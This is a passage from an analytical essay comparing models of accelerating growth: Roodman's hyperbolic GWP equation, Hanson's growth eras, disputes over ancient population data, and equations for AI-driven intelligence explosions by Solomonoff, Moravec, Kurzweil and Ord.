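| 1960s | 2.5% | 4.9% | 2002 |
| 1970s | 3.1% | 3.8% | 2023 |
| 1980s | 3.8% | 3.0% | 2045 |
| 1990s | 4.5% | 3.0% | 2054 |
| 2000s | 5.4% | 3.8% | 2053 |
| 2010s | 6.5% | 3.5% | 2066 |

World output grew much faster than the equation predicts after the Second World War, and has grown more slowly than it predicts since the 1980s. Over about 60 years, the predicted date of infinite output moved 71 years later. Population growth also slowed after 1965, but it kept falling, whereas output growth has stayed between 3% and 4% since the 1970s, which is roughly exponential. Part of that output growth came from poorer countries such as China catching up with richer ones, which can't go on forever.

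Roodman's own estimates have shifted in the same direction. If he ends the series in 2000, B is about 0.6 and the median explosion year is 2031. Adding the observations for 2010 and 2019 extends the data by 19 years and delays the median by 16 years, to 2047.

The forecast of 2047 is so early because growth in the model depends only on the current level of output, not on the previous year's growth. As a result, the simulated economy immediately grows at more than twice the actual rate from 2019 onwards. If acceleration had resumed in 2019 from the actual rate of 2.9%, with the same B, output would reach infinity about 62 years later, in 2081. So 2047 is probably too early even if output does start accelerating again.

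### Why standard models grow steadily

A defender of the equation can reply that two centuries are a small part of the record and that nobody has a good theory of why growth should stay constant. Roodman takes this reply seriously because of how standard growth models produce constant growth.

In his imaginary economy from the first section, output goes back into capital, labour, skills and technology. Capital can grow at a constant rate only if output grows equally fast, since new capital comes out of output. But if all four inputs grow by 1% a year, output grows by about 2%, and next year's investment is larger relative to the existing capital stock. Growth in capital then speeds up, as does growth in everything else, so the only constant growth rate possible in this economy is zero.

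Even zero growth is unstable. Roodman simulated two Stone Age economies that were identical except that one started with about 0.3% more technology, capital and skills. That economy stagnated for centuries and then exploded around 1800 (he chose the starting point to produce that date). The other declined for good.

Robert Solow's model avoids the explosion by having technology and labour grow at steady rates, whatever happens to output. If technology improves by 1% a year, the workforce grows by 1%, and capital accounts for 30% of production, output growth settles at about 2.4%. If capital grows faster than this, diminishing returns slow it down. Solow left open what sets the pace of technology, but it seems implausible that a society's wealth has no effect on how much it invents.

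Diminishing returns to research could slow the full loop down. But they would make growth constant only at one exact strength, which in Roodman's example economy is much greater than the strength he derives from US data for 1930–2015. With the US figure, his approximate formula gives a B of about 0.15. Growth is then still hyperbolic, though starting from the 2019 growth rate, output would take some 230 years to become infinite.

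### Two centuries of steady growth

US growth is evidence against this pattern, because it has shown no sustained acceleration like the one in the equation. Through booms and depressions, US income per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, a rate that raises income about 29-fold in two centuries. The US has been at or near the economic frontier for much of that time, so its growth is a better guide to the pace of new technology than the growth of countries that can copy existing methods.

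The economist Charles Jones has suggested that population growth is the ultimate source of steady economic growth, since more people have more ideas. Roodman objects that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of income per person. He concludes that we can't rule out that steady growth is a century-long pause in the acceleration. It could also be the start of a lasting slowdown.

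Davidson argues in Open Philanthropy's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* that once birth rates fell, more output no longer led to more people. This would explain why growth stopped accelerating, but not why growth per person then stayed so close to 1.7%.

Roodman is right that constant growth lacks a simple theory, but economists have observed it for two centuries, over the part of the record with the best data. The simple theory behind the acceleration depends on the broken link, and we can't tell from GWP figures whether anything will replace that link.

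### Explosion or collapse

Roodman takes the infinities as a sign of instability, which could end in explosion or collapse. To show how a collapse might happen, he added natural resources to the example economy. These include fuels, minerals, the grassland that people clear for farms, and the atmosphere's capacity to absorb greenhouse gases. Resources start out plentiful and renew by 0.1% a year, while production uses them up in proportion to output. At first they grow slowly, which makes the explosion come about a thousand years earlier. But as output soars, production uses up resources much faster than they renew. In the model, output is zero if any input is zero, so the economy collapses almost as soon as it takes off.

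Resources have so little weight in this economy that losing 90% of them would reduce output by only about a fifth, if the other inputs stayed the same. The collapse happens because production keeps using resources at the same rate per unit of output until none are left. People would probably react long before then, as prices rose and governments stepped in, and Roodman accepts that his fixed coefficients leave this out. Still, his simulation shows that a model can fit an accelerating past without going to infinity, so the infinity alone is a poor reason to reject all such models.

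However, the data support the explosion half of Roodman's conclusion much better than the collapse half. He fitted the explosive equation to GWP, and it gives almost no chance of collapse. He didn't fit the version with resources to any data, and its main parameters are illustrative guesses. Someone who fears a collapse therefore needs evidence about particular dangers, such as climate change, pandemics or nuclear war.

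### Giving the outside view a weight

Roodman offers his model as an outside view to consider alongside other forecasts. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that people make better predictions when they add the record of similar cases to what they know about the case at hand. Someone planning a new railway, for example, should find out how late and over budget other railways were.

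The inside view of the world economy implies much slower growth. Even in the United Nations' high projection, population growth slows from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. If the richest countries also keep growing at their usual pace, and poorer countries slow down as they catch up, as Japan did, world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less.

To combine the two views, one can give the model a weight, w, which is the probability that it describes the future correctly:

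chance of explosion = w × (chance if the model is right) + (1 − w) × (chance if it is wrong)

If someone gives the model a weight of 10%, its 50% probability of explosion by 2047 adds 0.1 × 50%, or 5 percentage points, to their own forecast. Explosion by 2100 is nearly certain if the model is right, so by then the model adds close to 10 points, the most it can add at that weight. Anyone who quotes 50% by 2047 as their own forecast is implying either that the model is certainly right or that they have other grounds for an equally high number.

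The weight given to Roodman's equation should depend partly on how well it has done. Suppose someone gave equal weight to the equation and to steady growth before seeing the four observations since 1990, and each observation was twice as likely under steady growth (an invented but not extreme figure). The odds against the equation would then be 16 to 1, and its weight would fall from 50% to about 6%.

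There are other reasons to keep the weight low. A railway planner can look at hundreds of railways, but Roodman's 36 observations are successive stages in the history of one world economy. The forecast is also outside the range of his data, in which world growth never reached 6% a year in any decade. A participant in Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a debate about AI and growth, says that economists should trust a model less the further they take it from the conditions it was built to explain.

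But a reader can give this equation little weight and still think that growth can speed up again. Someone extending the trend from 1700 would have thought the industrial revolution unlikely, even using Roodman's accelerating equation. The more general possibility of another speedup belongs in the second term of the formula and implies no particular date.

Evidence about AI mostly belongs in the second term too. In *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Davidson gives AI at least a 10% chance of causing explosive growth this century. He had already considered Roodman's model alongside other evidence when he reached that figure, so adding the model's 5% to it would be a mistake. If AI is also the most likely way for growth to follow Roodman's curve, the two probabilities are largely for the same event.

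## Growth as a series of eras, and doubts about the ancient data

In Roodman's equation, growth speeds up a little with every increase in output. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, instead divided the same record into eras of foraging, farming and industry, each with its own constant growth rate. In this model, growth accelerates only while one era gives way to the next.

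### Steady parts and an accelerating total

Suppose farming produces 1,000 units a year and doubles every 1,000 years, while industry starts at 1 unit and doubles every 20 years.

| Year | Farming | Industry | Total | Growth of the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,001 | 0.07% |
| 100 | 1,072 | 32 | 1,104 | 0.17% |
| 200 | 1,149 | 1,024 | 2,173 | 1.7% |
| 300 | 1,231 | 32,768 | 33,999 | 3.3% |
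| 400 | 1,320 | 1,048,576 | 1,049,896 | 3.5% |

Farming grows by 0.07% a year throughout, and industry by 3.5%. Total growth speeds up because industry's share rises, and stops speeding up once industry makes up nearly all of the total.

At year 300, growth is about to level off. But someone who saw only years 0 and 300 would find that output had risen 34-fold and the growth rate 46-fold. That implies a B of about 1.09, close to the value in the 1960 doomsday paper, and the time-left rule would predict infinite output in 28 years.

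### Hanson's estimates

Hanson took the economist Brad De Long's series of world output and replaced its oldest population figures, which gave him 54 observations going back to 2 million BCE. A sum of four exponentials fit them with an average error of 1.8%, while the best hyperbola had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. However, the sum has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three, so the sum was bound to fit better.

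One of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, didn't match any recognisable era. The sum needed it because the change from farming to industry was so gradual. Hanson therefore preferred a version with three terms and an adjustable speed of transition, in which two modes with outputs x and y combine as:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

With a = 1 this is an ordinary sum. The switch is sharper when a is larger. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from foraging to farming and 0.094 for the change from farming to industry. He suggested that farming competed with foraging for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industrial technology improved farming.

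| Era | Output doubles every | Faster than the era before | Doublings of output in the era |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times | at least 9.2 |

These steps lie close to a hyperbola. Output doubled 16.5 times over the first two eras, while the growth rate doubled about 15 times, which corresponds to a B of about 0.9. So a series of eras and a smooth curve can both seem to fit the same history.

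The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is much shorter than any the world economy has achieved. Hanson attributed this to the transition still being under way, and in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* he again expected output to approach a doubling time of about six years. In his preferred model, the old and new modes contribute equally in 2020, so growth should then be halfway between their rates, at about 5.5% a year. World output grew by about 3.5% a year in the 2010s, so the recent slowdown counts against Hanson's model as well as Roodman's.

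Hanson also tested his models using only data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it actually grew 37-fold. That is impressively close, although Hanson chose the number of terms after seeing the whole record. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth.

### The date and speed of a next era

To forecast another era, Hanson assumed that it would outpace industry by about as much as earlier eras had outpaced the ones before them. He added a mode before foraging, the growth of the largest animal brains, which had doubled in size every 34 million years. Growth in the foraging era was about 150 times faster. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by the speed-ups from brains to foraging, foraging to farming, and farming to industry gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks, depending on the speed-up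 used.

The close agreement between these numbers is misleading because they come from only three ratios, one of which compares brains with economies. When Hanson used the sum of four exponentials instead, the next doubling time could be anything from 18 days to 4 years.

The timing is even less certain. If the industrial era contained as many doublings of output as foraging or farming, the next era should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. If the industrial era lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the next era would arrive in 2072. Hanson got 2067, 2075 and 2120 by counting doublings of each mode's own output instead of total output. All the future dates assume that growth keeps speeding up towards the six-year doubling time. If output keeps doubling about every 20 years, as it does now, the industrial era would not complete 16 doublings until the 2130s.

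Hanson worked through a case in which such an era has a doubling time of 2.3 weeks and first becomes noticeable in 2041. By 2047, output grows by a larger factor than it had in the previous two million years. He expected physical limits to stop growth within a few decades at most, and accepted that they might also prevent a new era. In the May 2000 version, he found it "hard to escape the conclusion" that a dramatic change was likely within a century, but by December he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" that one might happen.

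Roodman objects that Hanson's equation doesn't explain why eras begin. Taken literally, it implies that every mode already existed two million years ago but was too small to notice. If the modes are simply added together, industrial output at that time would have been a decimal with about 40,000 zeros before its first nonzero digit. Hanson answers that a new mode may need an economy of a certain size or density before it can start. This is plausible, but nobody knows how large an economy the next one would need.

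Roodman also points out that if the jumps continue, each era will be much shorter than the last, and infinitely many eras will fit into a finite time. So a series of eras of steady growth can lead to a singularity too. But Hanson's data contain only two jumps in output, which is very little evidence that the jumps will continue forever.

### How people arrived at the ancient figures

Both models depend on figures for periods when nobody counted the world's population. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

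The usual source for later centuries is the atlas by McEvedy and Jones, which Roodman also used. Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, concludes that the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. Averaging many guesses doesn't help if they share the same assumptions. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who commented on Garfinkel's post, notes that historians often filled gaps using their own ideas about how populations grow. A curve fitted to such figures may partly reflect those ideas.

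Hanson's estimate for the foraging era depends on even less data. His series starts with 10,000 people in 2 million BCE, a figure based on genetic evidence. Growing from there to the atlas's 4 million people in 10,000 BCE requires one doubling every 230,000 years, almost exactly the doubling time he estimates for the era. Another commenter on Garfinkel's post warns that geneticists measure "effective population size", which reflects genetic diversity. If one tribe wipes out another and spreads across its land, this measure can fall while the number of people rises.

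### What remains without the weakest figures

Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population data from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding later observations one at a time. Until the data reached about 1750, he couldn't rule out exponential growth (a B of 0), though he could rule out a B of 1. With data up to 1700, the plausible range for B was roughly −0.2 to 0.5.

The result changes if long intervals get more weight than short ones. B is then clearly above 0 for most of the period, but mainly because of one observation, which covers 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without it, Garfinkel again found no clear acceleration until around the Industrial Revolution.

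Adding the modern data doesn't settle the question, because any lasting jump in growth produces a positive B. Garfinkel's example is a population that doesn't grow before 1700 and then grows by a steady 2% a year.

Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological estimates of past populations in some regions, which researchers make by counting the bones, charcoal and other remains dated to each period. Most of their graphs show a short burst of growth, often around the start of intensive farming, and then a level or falling population. This looks more like a series of eras than a smooth acceleration. But he relied on published graphs and did no statistical analysis of his own, and he saw about a one-in-three chance that such data can't help to decide between the two patterns.

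Evidence on income is better for the centuries just before industrialization. *Dating the Great Divergence* (Goldstone 2021) used new Dutch and British figures to show that even these leading economies had no sustained strong growth in income per person before 1750, and perhaps not before 1800. Income rose for a few decades at a time, then stagnated for long periods. This supports a late break in the growth of income per person, but total output could still have been accelerating before then through faster population growth.

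The better data show a large acceleration around the Industrial Revolution, but they are too weak to show whether growth had already been speeding up for thousands of years.

### The case for a smooth curve

Christiano agrees that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very poor, and he gives an example of how much they matter. Suppose population grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same pace since 10,000 BCE, it would have increased 13,000-fold by the year 1, from 4 million people to 52 billion, so growth must have been slower at first. But if population only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase, to 400 million, which is high but far more believable. A moderate error in one ancient figure could therefore remove most of the evidence that growth accelerated during the farming era.

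Christiano thinks people who discard these figures should keep whichever view they found more plausible beforehand. He prefers the smooth curve because it has fewer adjustable numbers, and because growth accelerated for centuries after 1500, when the data are better. Three separate exponentials fit that period badly. Garfinkel replies that a transition between eras could easily take centuries and follow an irregular path. Potatoes and maize from the Americas also raised populations in Europe and China after 1500, and this may have been a one-off gain.

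Roodman says Garfinkel spent too much effort on whether B equals 1, since any B above 0 leads to a singularity. Garfinkel accepted this criticism. His range for B in the data up to 1700 extends to 0.5, so it allows for fairly strong acceleration as well as none. Roodman also accepts that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and gives significant weight to the possibility that those episodes are over.

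Garfinkel's best argument for separate eras comes from geography. If more people mean more ideas, it is odd that industry began in Britain rather than China, which had about thirty times as many people and similar technology. He mentions economic historian Robert Allen's explanation that growing trade raised English wages while coal stayed cheap, which made labour-saving machines unusually profitable. Christiano answers that a few centuries are a short time in a history of twelve thousand years, and that China would probably have industrialised soon after Europe. Garfinkel says most economic historians disagree, because innovation in China showed little sign of picking up.

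Garfinkel seems to have the stronger case on this point, but it mainly weakens the claim that population caused the acceleration. World growth could still have followed a rough hyperbola for other reasons.

### Has growth already peaked?

The philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that growth may have peaked for good. A passage quoted in the comments on *Hyperbolic growth* supports this by comparing growth rates across doublings of output instead of years. In 1955, world output was about $5.4 trillion and growing at just under 6% a year. Output has since doubled four times, to about $87 trillion, while the growth rate has fallen by almost half. Earlier in history, the growth rate had always clearly increased over four doublings, apart from rare fluctuations.

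This is strong evidence against a smooth hyperbola. With Roodman's B, four doublings should have made growth more than four times as fast. It is weaker evidence against a new era still to come, because growth in Hanson's model can stay level for seven to nine doublings between jumps. The comparison with earlier history also relies on De Long's ancient figures. Growth in 1955 was unusually high partly because countries were still recovering from the Second World War.

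The broken link between output and population is one possible reason for a lasting peak in growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* says that without that link, output could double much faster than every 10 to 20 years only if fertility changed radically or machines replaced human labour. In his summary for Open Philanthropy, Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns each ended with a burst of innovation, such as the European Enlightenment. These examples show that a slowdown can end, but they are weak evidence about whether this one will end within a century.

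### What two transitions can support

Holden Karnofsky's *A note on historical economic growth* treats as undisputed that growth since the Industrial Revolution has been dramatically faster than in the two much longer phases before it. A future jump would therefore have precedents whether or not the smooth curve is right. Garfinkel thinks that, given two past jumps, the probability of at least one more should be above 50%. But this estimate doesn't specify when the next jump would happen, and any forecast for this century depends heavily on how one measures the time between jumps.

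Hanson's eras contain two jumps in about 27 doublings of output to date. If the chance of a jump is the same in every doubling, it is about 7% each time. With output doubling every 20 years, that makes roughly a 25% chance of a jump by 2100. But if the chance is the same in every year, two jumps in twelve thousand years give only about a 1% chance by 2100. The higher figure makes more sense if new eras depend on economic growth, as Hanson suggests, but two jumps are too few to show whether they do. Neither figure includes evidence about current technology, and someone who thinks growth has peaked for good should use a lower figure.

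If Hanson is right about how eras begin, totals such as world output are also the wrong place to look for early signs of a new one, because a new mode of growth would first appear as a small part of the economy, already growing at its own fast rate. Anton Howes, a historian of the Industrial Revolution who also commented on Garfinkel's post, points out that even an astonishing improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have affected total output, because most of the economy was agricultural.

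Hanson gives scientific journals as a possible example from the last transition. Their number has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output took around a century to double. Most fast-growing sectors slow down before they transform the economy, so rapid growth in one sector isn't enough to predict a new era. In 2000, Hanson's most suggestive example was computer hardware, which had been doubling every one to two years for decades.

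## Computers that design faster computers

Engineers use computers to design better computers. If computers could also do the engineers' thinking, each improvement would speed up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and several later writers turned the idea into equations.

In the simplest version, AI researchers running on computers take two years to double computing speed. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The infinite series of doublings ends after four years. This is hyperbolic growth with a B of 1, the same shape as the 1960 population curve, but research speeds up instead of births. Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, uses this version as a toy model, which he takes from a more detailed one by the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff.

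### Solomonoff's two equations

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, didn't assume that the machines would think faster and faster. In his model, falling prices let a fixed budget buy more and more of them. He wrote c for the size of the computer science community, human and artificial together, and x for the computing power a dollar buys. Both start at 1, when machines first match human researchers:

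dc/dt = R·x

growth rate of x = A·c

R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. An R of 0.1 buys, at the starting price, a tenth as many researchers each year as there are humans in the field. A is 0.173, which makes computing power per dollar double every four years if humans work alone. Together the equations give:

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic. The community's size becomes infinite after about 4.5 years if R is 1, 11 years if R is 0.1, and 21.4 years if R is 0.01. (Solomonoff printed 4.62, 11.11 and 21.51 years, each slightly longer than his equation gives.) Cutting the budget to a hundredth delays this by only about 17 years. The next table uses an R of 0.1.

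| Years from the start | Size of the community | Computing power per dollar | Time for the price to halve |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years |
| 5.3 | 2 | 3.6 | 2 years |
| 9.8 | 10 | 87 | 5 months |
| 10.9 | 100 | 8,700 | 2 weeks |

Solomonoff knew that the equations would break down near the infinity, but he thought it very likely that the community could grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years. For that, the price of computing would have to halve every two weeks, as the last row shows. Even tenfold growth would require a halving every five months, far faster than the four years he started from.

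His dates depended on the price of hardware. He guessed that a machine with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985. He put the whole community at ten thousand such machines, which would cost $100 billion. Ten halvings over forty years would bring this down to about $100 million. Spending $10 million a year would then make R equal to 0.1, and the process would start in 2025 and reach infinity in 2036. But the start also required machines that could do the research, and he thought the general theory of problem solving behind them might take from 1 to 50 years.

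The model leaves out diminishing returns, so twice as many researchers always make twice as much progress, however much has already been discovered. Solomonoff suspected that even this was too cautious. In an afterthought, he argued that the parts of one large machine could share ideas far better than human colleagues can, so a machine n times as large would be much more than n times as productive. The programmer Hal Finney, quoted by Hanson (1999) in *Re: Hans Moravec*, argued the opposite about a similar model. He expected returns to diminish and coordination to become harder as the number of computers grew. Neither offered measurements, and whether the loop accelerates at all depends on which of them is right.

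### How much feedback is enough

The roboticist Hans Moravec developed the model Finney criticised to find out how strong the feedback had to be. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed. For example, a better algorithm might halve the work, and a better circuit might double the number of components that fit in a given space. If W is knowledge and V is speed, then V = e^W. If humans add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows at an ordinary exponential rate.

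In the version he found most realistic, computers gradually add to the human effort:

dW/dt = 1 + V

The 1 is the human contribution and V is the computers'. If speed doubles every two years with humans alone, it becomes infinite exactly two years after the two contributions are equal. When computers contribute only a tenth as much as humans, speed is about seven years from becoming infinite, yet progress is just 10% faster than it would be without them. So someone watching the pace of progress would have little warning.

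Moravec thought V = e^W was "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete. He tried weaker assumptions and was surprised by how far he could weaken them before the infinity disappeared. It remained when speed grew only as the square of knowledge, but not when speed was proportional to knowledge.

Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, looked more closely at the gap between those two cases. He solved the growth equation with an exponent slightly above 1:

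dx/dt = x^(1 + 1/n)

The solution reaches infinity at time n. This is time 1 for an exponent of 2, time 10 for an exponent of 1.1, and time 100 for an exponent of 1.01. Any exponent above 1 produces an infinity, but it can be too distant to matter. If computing power initially doubles every two years, an exponent of 1.01 puts the infinity almost 290 years away.

Moravec then tried x·(1 + log x), which rises faster than x but more slowly than any power of x above 1. This gave a double exponential, which grows enormously but stays finite at any finite time. When he squared the logarithm, growth again reached infinity in finite time.

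### Kurzweil's double exponential

The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred a curve that doesn't reach infinity in finite time, though he did more than anyone to popularize the word "singularity". In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the mathematical appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge about building computers, and that computers add to that knowledge in proportion to their power and to the resources people devote to computing. If those resources grow exponentially, the growth rate of knowledge does too, so knowledge grows as a double exponential.

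Kurzweil estimated that computing power per dollar doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle, and every year by the time he wrote. The curve he fitted to these machines accelerates gently, with a doubling time that falls from about 4 years in 1900 to about 8 months in 2049, halving about every 57 years. In the toy model, the doubling time halves with every doubling. So accelerating growth in computing power per dollar is compatible with growth much less dramatic than Solomonoff's.

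Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, found a weak point in Kurzweil's equations. They treat resources for computing as growing at a fixed rate, regardless of how much knowledge there is. But if better technology makes the economy richer, people will presumably spend more on computing, and any such feedback makes the equations reach infinity at a finite date.

Kurzweil rejected faster growth mainly because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. Those limits are a good reason to expect the growth to end, but they don't help to choose between equations for the period before then, because a double exponential would also outgrow any finite supply.

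### When the doublings add up

Ord's August 2026 paper gives a general test for whether a growth equation reaches infinity. He writes A for an AI system's capability and lets its speed of improvement be any function of its present level:

dA/dt = f(A)

Growth is superexponential if f(A)/A, the percentage growth rate, rises without limit. Whether it reaches infinity depends on how long the climb takes. Gaining a small amount dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time for the whole climb from the starting level A₀ is:

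t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, the curve has a singularity at t*. (f(A) must also stay above zero all the way up, or growth stops.)

The function f(A) = A·log(A) satisfies the condition for superexponential growth but has an infinite t*. Its growth rate is proportional to log(A), and therefore to the number of doublings so far, so the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If the first doubling takes 24 months, the next ones take 12, 8 and 6. The sum of these times grows without limit, so A never reaches infinity. With A·log(A)², the doubling times shrink roughly as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. If the first again takes 24 months, all of them together take about 39 months.

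In the series of 24, 12, 8 and 6 months, the quantity never becomes infinite in a finite time, but it still doubles ten times in about 6 years and a thousand times in about 15. A thousand doublings would take any physical quantity past any conceivable limit.

Ord gives an example of how A·log(A) could come about. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and having more colleagues to learn from makes each one slightly more productive, in proportion to the logarithm of A. (He later found that Kurzweil had justified the same formula in a similar way.) But Ord thinks this would be little more than a curiosity if improvement were continuous, because slightly weaker or stronger feedback would give a different kind of growth.

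### Loops that take time

The differential equations above assume that an improvement speeds up research instantly. In practice, people have to design a chip, manufacture it and install it before it can help design the next one. Ord compares this to the howl when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker. From a loudspeaker 30 metres away, sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. These steps are so short that a smooth curve describes the howl well enough for most purposes, but one turn of an AI research loop may last months or years.

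Ord shows that if this generation time is constant, growth can never reach infinity, however large each improvement is, because only a finite number of generations happen before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, Roodman's imaginary economy moves in steps of one generation, so its feedback produces double exponential growth instead of the hyperbolic growth it would produce if it acted continuously.

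To reach infinity, a loop must complete infinitely many turns in a finite time. Ord proves that this happens only if the generation times add up to a finite total. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps. The improvements, added together over all those turns, must also exceed every limit. With T for the generation time and ΔA for the improvement in each turn:

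A reaches infinity at a finite date exactly when ΣT is finite and ΣΔA is infinite.

Doing much better on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Suppose successive turns take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each multiplies A by 2^A, which soon gives numbers too long to write down. A still doesn't reach infinity in finite time, because the lengths of the turns add up to an infinite total. Now suppose the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. Although the improvements keep shrinking, this loop does reach infinity, after about 100 times the length of its first turn.

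Generation time is easily confused with doubling time. A loop that always takes 12 months might improve a system 2-fold the first time, 4-fold the second and 16-fold the third. The doubling time falls from 12 months to 6 and then to 3, and would keep falling towards zero, while the generation time stays at 12 months. Someone who extrapolated the falling doubling times would predict infinite improvement in a finite time, which this loop can't produce.

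### A three-month floor

In the toy model, each turn of the loop doubles speed, and the turns take 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, so speed becomes infinite at month 48. If no turn can take less than three months, the first five turns take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 3 months. Speed is then up 32-fold at month 48, compared with 4-fold if every doubling had taken two years. After that, speed doubles every three months, which is exponential growth of 16-fold a year.

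The length of the floor makes a moderate difference at month 48 and a very large one afterwards.

| Shortest possible turn | Speed at month 48 | Speed at month 60 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 8 | 16 |
| 6 months | 16 | 64 |
| 3 months | 32 | 512 |
| 1 month | 64 | about 262,000 |

The most useful question about such a loop is how short each cycle can get. *Re: Whose fault are the infinities?*, a 1999 mailing-list message, raised this question in reply to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had asked what would happen to the two-year doubling of computing speed once AI systems did the research. The message argued that the time needed to move atoms into position would eventually dominate.

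Ord gives rough generation times for different loops. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method used to print the finest patterns on today's chips, would take decades. Better pretraining, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data, takes months. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds.

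The fast loops can't fully replace the slow ones. A system that keeps redesigning its scaffold will find some improvements, but the model inside stays the same, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly. The chip loop may have much more room for improvement, but it moves slowly. An explosion that relies on several loops could speed up as AI systems take over the work in each, then settle at a pace set by its slowest essential stage.

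Because so much depends on these times, Ord suggests requiring the leading AI companies to report them. He specifically mentions pretraining and the later stage in which models learn by trial and error on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### Ceilings

A minimum generation time limits how fast capability can grow. Physics also limits how high it can go, though the ultimate limits seem very distant. Sandberg cites a physical bound under which a one-kilogram system about one metre in size can store up to roughly 10^43 bits. Exponential growth cannot continue forever, because nothing travels faster than light and the volume of space that a civilisation can reach therefore grows only as the cube of time.

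Ord thinks an intelligence explosion could stop far below such limits. The best possible silicon chip may be much worse than the best possible computer, and the best neural network may use that chip poorly. Training data may contain too little about some subjects, especially things people know from experience and never write down. A system could also become so large and complicated that further improvements cause as many problems as they solve. He therefore objects to the common assumption that an explosion would continue until AI was as intelligent as anything can be. Explosions that start from different systems might end at quite different levels of intelligence.

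He expects progress to go through several phases. It starts as exponential growth at the pace of human research. As AI systems do more of the work, generation times fall and the growth rate climbs, making growth superexponential. When generation times can't fall further, growth settles into a much faster exponential. Finally, capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

This sequence assumes that each turn multiplies capability by about the same factor. It also assumes that AI systems reach the shortest generation time well before the ceiling. If they reached the ceiling first, the fast exponential phase might hardly exist, and progress would speed up and then stall.

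### What early measurements can show

Researchers could try to identify an explosion early by measuring how f(A) rises as A rises. If doubling A more than doubles the speed of improvement, the standard growth equation has a B above 0 and predicts an infinity. Ord warns that this inference depends on the equation holding at levels nobody has reached.

Suppose the speed of improvement, f(A), equals A² until A reaches 100 and 100·A from then on. Every measurement below 100 fits a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, but growth becomes exponential at 100. Or suppose doubling A raises f(A) by only 40% until A reaches 100, after which f(A) rises as A². The early measurements then suggest that percentage growth will keep slowing, but A still reaches infinity in finite time. Even perfectly precise measurements below 100 would not reveal either change.

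The data are also very imprecise. Moravec's results show that an exponent of 1.01 leads to an infinity while 1.00 does not, and no existing measure of AI capability could distinguish between them. That error would hardly matter, since the infinity at 1.01 is so distant, but confusing 1.0 with 1.3 would matter a great deal and may be just as easy with a short, noisy record.

Switching between a measure and its logarithm can change whether growth looks superexponential, but not whether it has a singularity. If a chess program's strength went to infinity on a certain date, its rating, which is a logarithm of strength, would too.

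Ord still counts a measured response above this threshold as limited evidence for an explosion, and one below it as limited evidence against. He would combine this with evidence about whether the response is getting stronger or weaker, and about how far and how quickly generation times can fall. For instance, we can learn something about the future from a chip factory's minimum production time that we can't learn by fitting a curve to past performance.

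### What a defender can still claim

A defender of explosive models can accept all of this, since a hyperbola can be useful even if it fails before the infinity. Sandberg criticised economists who choose their equations to rule out the infinity. One paper he quotes allows only equations in which knowledge neither starts from zero nor becomes infinite at a finite date. Of the equations it considers, only exactly exponential growth qualifies. Sandberg saw no reason why such a simple model should have to hold for all time.

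But anyone who argues that the curve could hold for many orders of magnitude before it fails needs to show that the generation time can shrink enough. In the example with a three-month floor, the hyperbola is correct only until month 45, when speed has risen 16-fold. In general, if each generation doubles speed, the factor by which speed can grow along the hyperbola is roughly the factor by which the generation time can shrink. For speed to grow a millionfold this way, a generation time that starts at two years would have to shrink to about a minute.

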